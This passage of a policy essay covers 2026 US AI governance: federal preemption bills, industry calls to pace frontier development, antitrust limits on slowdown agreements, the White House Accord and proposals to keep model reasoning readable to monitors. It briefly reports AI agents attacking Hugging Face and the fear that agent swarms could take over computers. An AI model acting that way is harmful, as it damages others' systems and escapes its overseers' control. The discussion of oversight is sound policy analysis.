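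The proposal in Congress has changed a great deal since the 99-to-1 vote. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, which one safety group said did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

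On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a revised outline. Its "floor preemption" would override state laws weaker than the federal standard but keep stronger ones in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would also require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build better AI. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. Democrats will need Republican votes to pass such a law, because they will have 56 Senate seats from January, while most bills need 60 votes and overriding a veto takes 67.

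Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that everyone on the panel at a debate on 1 December wanted more oversight of AI. The remaining dispute is partly technical. Fiefia opposed even a temporary freeze and said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers of the CCIA answered that state laws can contradict one another, for instance when one requires a company to check users' ages and another restricts keeping the information needed to do so. A federal floor would address Fiefia's objection better than Schruers's, because companies would still face different rules in the stricter states.

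### The calls for a slower pace

None of these rules limits how fast a company may develop AI. In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the companies asked Washington to support an international effort that would make a slowdown possible. They complained of intense pressure to keep up with competitors. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The AI Daily Brief reports that critics called the letter a bid for regulatory capture and naive about China, and asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. The last objection misses the point if each company would stop only if the others did, though it is fair when directed at signatories who ran a company.

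On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI had begun to help build its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be able to take over computers across the internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the weak models of that time about how advanced AI might go wrong. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

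He proposed that each company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an understanding with China and other authoritarian states. He didn't ask companies to stop training.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him, though Hassabis said the details needed work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed "deliberate pacing", according to The New York Times. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

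Jensen Huang opposed more regulation, and Nvidia earns more when AI developers buy more chips. Mark Zuckerberg had warned that rules slowing American releases would give China the lead. Sacks objected that the laboratories set the frontier themselves, which implies that they could simply slow down. Trump and Chinese state media both rejected the idea. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. China had some reason for suspicion, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies.

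Critics of the industry were suspicious for another reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. He doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* repeats the charge of regulatory capture.

The post in Anthropic's name answers that the company wants limits only on the very best models, so that smaller rivals could catch up. Such a rule would burden Anthropic more than a start-up. Whether that remains true depends on who sets the threshold and whether they raise it as ordinary models improve. A fixed threshold would eventually cover the small companies too.

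### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Competition law may prevent even companies that trust each other from making such an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. As Lawfare explains, courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up markets, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Lawfare calls an agreement to pause AI development a hard case.

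Whether AI companies may legally agree to slow down together is a hard question, because the agreement would resemble a cartel but the companies would say they were preventing a disaster. American courts have been wary of that defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and held that a group can't defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

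Sharing safety tests is much easier to defend, since it can improve products without limiting how many a company sells. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that an existing law on joint research only partly protects companies.

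Within a week of Amodei's essay, on 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the developers. They claim that the companies' leaders agreed to a slowdown, mostly on the day the essay appeared, and that customers would get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, so to win they need to prove that the companies made an agreement. A few friendly posts on X are weak evidence of one, but a company's lawyers might still reasonably tell its chief executive to stop posting.

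Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Altman as saying that companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption to start making AI safer. But companies did seek a broad exemption from Congress and regulators, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration was accusing them of trying to keep out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), which is much less friendly to big companies, calls the request a ruse.

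Their suspicion is reasonable if the exemption is broad, because companies that could discuss anything with their rivals in the name of safety could also discuss prices. A narrow exemption would be safer, for example one that covers only written agreements on safety, lasts a few years and requires a public official to attend the talks. A law that slows all the companies would avoid the problem altogether, since they may lawfully ask for one and obeying it isn't conspiracy.

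### The White House Accord

Google's Sundar Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman signed the voluntary Accord with Trump on 29 September. It calls for each company to monitor its models during training and deployment, give an internal team the power to check this work, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the process.

The Accord does not mention slowing down. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes that the text is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout and sets no penalties, and argues that its terms fall short of what several signatories had publicly demanded that month. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as a call to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". AI Central also suspects a trap for smaller companies, because the signatories already have the staff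 to carry out these measures, which the text says might later become law. That could happen, but a law could exempt small developers, as SB 53 does.

The original text contained no deadlines. On 3 December officials met the companies and set some, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- by 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for bringing in internal controls
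- by 31 January 2027, adopt minimum standards for those controls
- by the same date, aim to have an independent board committee review compliance

The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and said they needed standards for auditing safety controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). Without such standards, each company could decide what its auditor should look for. The deadlines make the Accord easier to check than the Seoul commitments, since outsiders can see in January whether a company has named an auditor, though they still won't know whether the audit was any good.

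### Amodei's proposal for a law

Amodei went much further on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require frontier companies to accept risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. Under the proposal, as Diario TI describes it, government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

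This would meet several objections to his September essay. A public agency would set the thresholds, so companies wouldn't have to agree on them in private, and the law would bind any company that refused to cooperate. But he gives no figures for the thresholds, which would determine how much the law slowed anyone down.

Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day waiting period, which Reuters pointed out is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. The difference could look like hypocrisy, and it is also what one would expect from a company that thinks a long wait is worthwhile only if its rivals wait too. That was the argument for dropping the pause pledge in February.

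Mowshowitz supports most of the proposal but doubts that risk reports and tests would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He also complains that Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable without saying whether he would want one that included China. Amodei's answer matters to campaigners deciding whether to treat him as an ally. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Democrats to push for legislation in January but thinks the White House may respond coldly.

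### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Balesni and Greenblatt discussed a narrower proposal, in which companies would promise to keep their models' reasoning readable. The promise wouldn't limit how capable a model could become.

Companies would give up more by promising to keep reasoning readable if designs that write down less of it proved faster or more capable. Each company would then gain by abandoning readable reasoning while its rivals kept it. Outsiders might not find out for months, because the evidence lies in the model's design, which companies guard closely even from embedded evaluators. Readable reasoning can also be incomplete, so a useful promise would need to set a minimum score on a test of how well monitors catch bad behaviour.

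Competition law would probably be less of an obstacle to common standards than to a general slowdown, since industries often agree on technical safety standards. An agreement to avoid a whole class of designs could still hold back a better product, so companies would want legal advice before signing. As a practical first step, evaluators could run the same monitoring test at each company and publish the scores. Companies would not have to reveal their own architectures or trust rivals' descriptions of theirs.

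### Hostility, commercial interest and accidents

Agreements on common standards did not become rarer as the insults grew worse, which suggests that hostility isn't what prevents them. California passed SB 53 while investors were raising money to oppose such laws, and Trump signed the Accord about two weeks after calling the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. Musk and Altman put aside their feud to support Amodei.

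Hostility may have done more harm to the request for an antitrust exemption. Officials who believed the companies were sincere might have offered a narrow one, and calling the request "moat-digging" made that harder. But opponents of monopoly who have little in common with the White House reached the same conclusion, so the exemption could have failed even under a friendlier administration. The letter against Utah's bill is weaker evidence that hostility did harm, because the administration opposed state rules in general and the bill's author was a Republican.

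Commercial interest explains more of what the texts contain. xAI signed the chapter of the European code that didn't affect its training data. SB 53 passed without the audits in SB 1047, and the Accord asks for controls that the companies largely had already. Companies usually accept a standard once it requires little of them. Commercial interest explains Amodei's proposal less well, since he is asking for a regulator that could block his own company's models. Anthropic might still expect to pass the tests more easily than its competitors, and nobody can rule that out without figures for the thresholds.

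The accidents of 2026 changed what people were willing to discuss. The employees' letter came a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei's essay cited the attack. The senators who heard evidence on rogue AI seemed to want stricter liability for developers, according to an observer quoted by thezvi. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to help investigate future incidents.

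Yet by early December the attack had produced no federal statute, though it had led to promises, a voluntary accord and many proposals. The largest change to the federal bill came after an election. Coxon's resignation and the campaign also drew attention to AI, so the attack was not the only cause of these developments. Common standards don't require an accident either, since the Seoul commitments, the European code and SB 53 all came before the summer of 2026. Accidents seem to get hostile groups to negotiate, but what they agree to still depends on the cost and on who has the votes.
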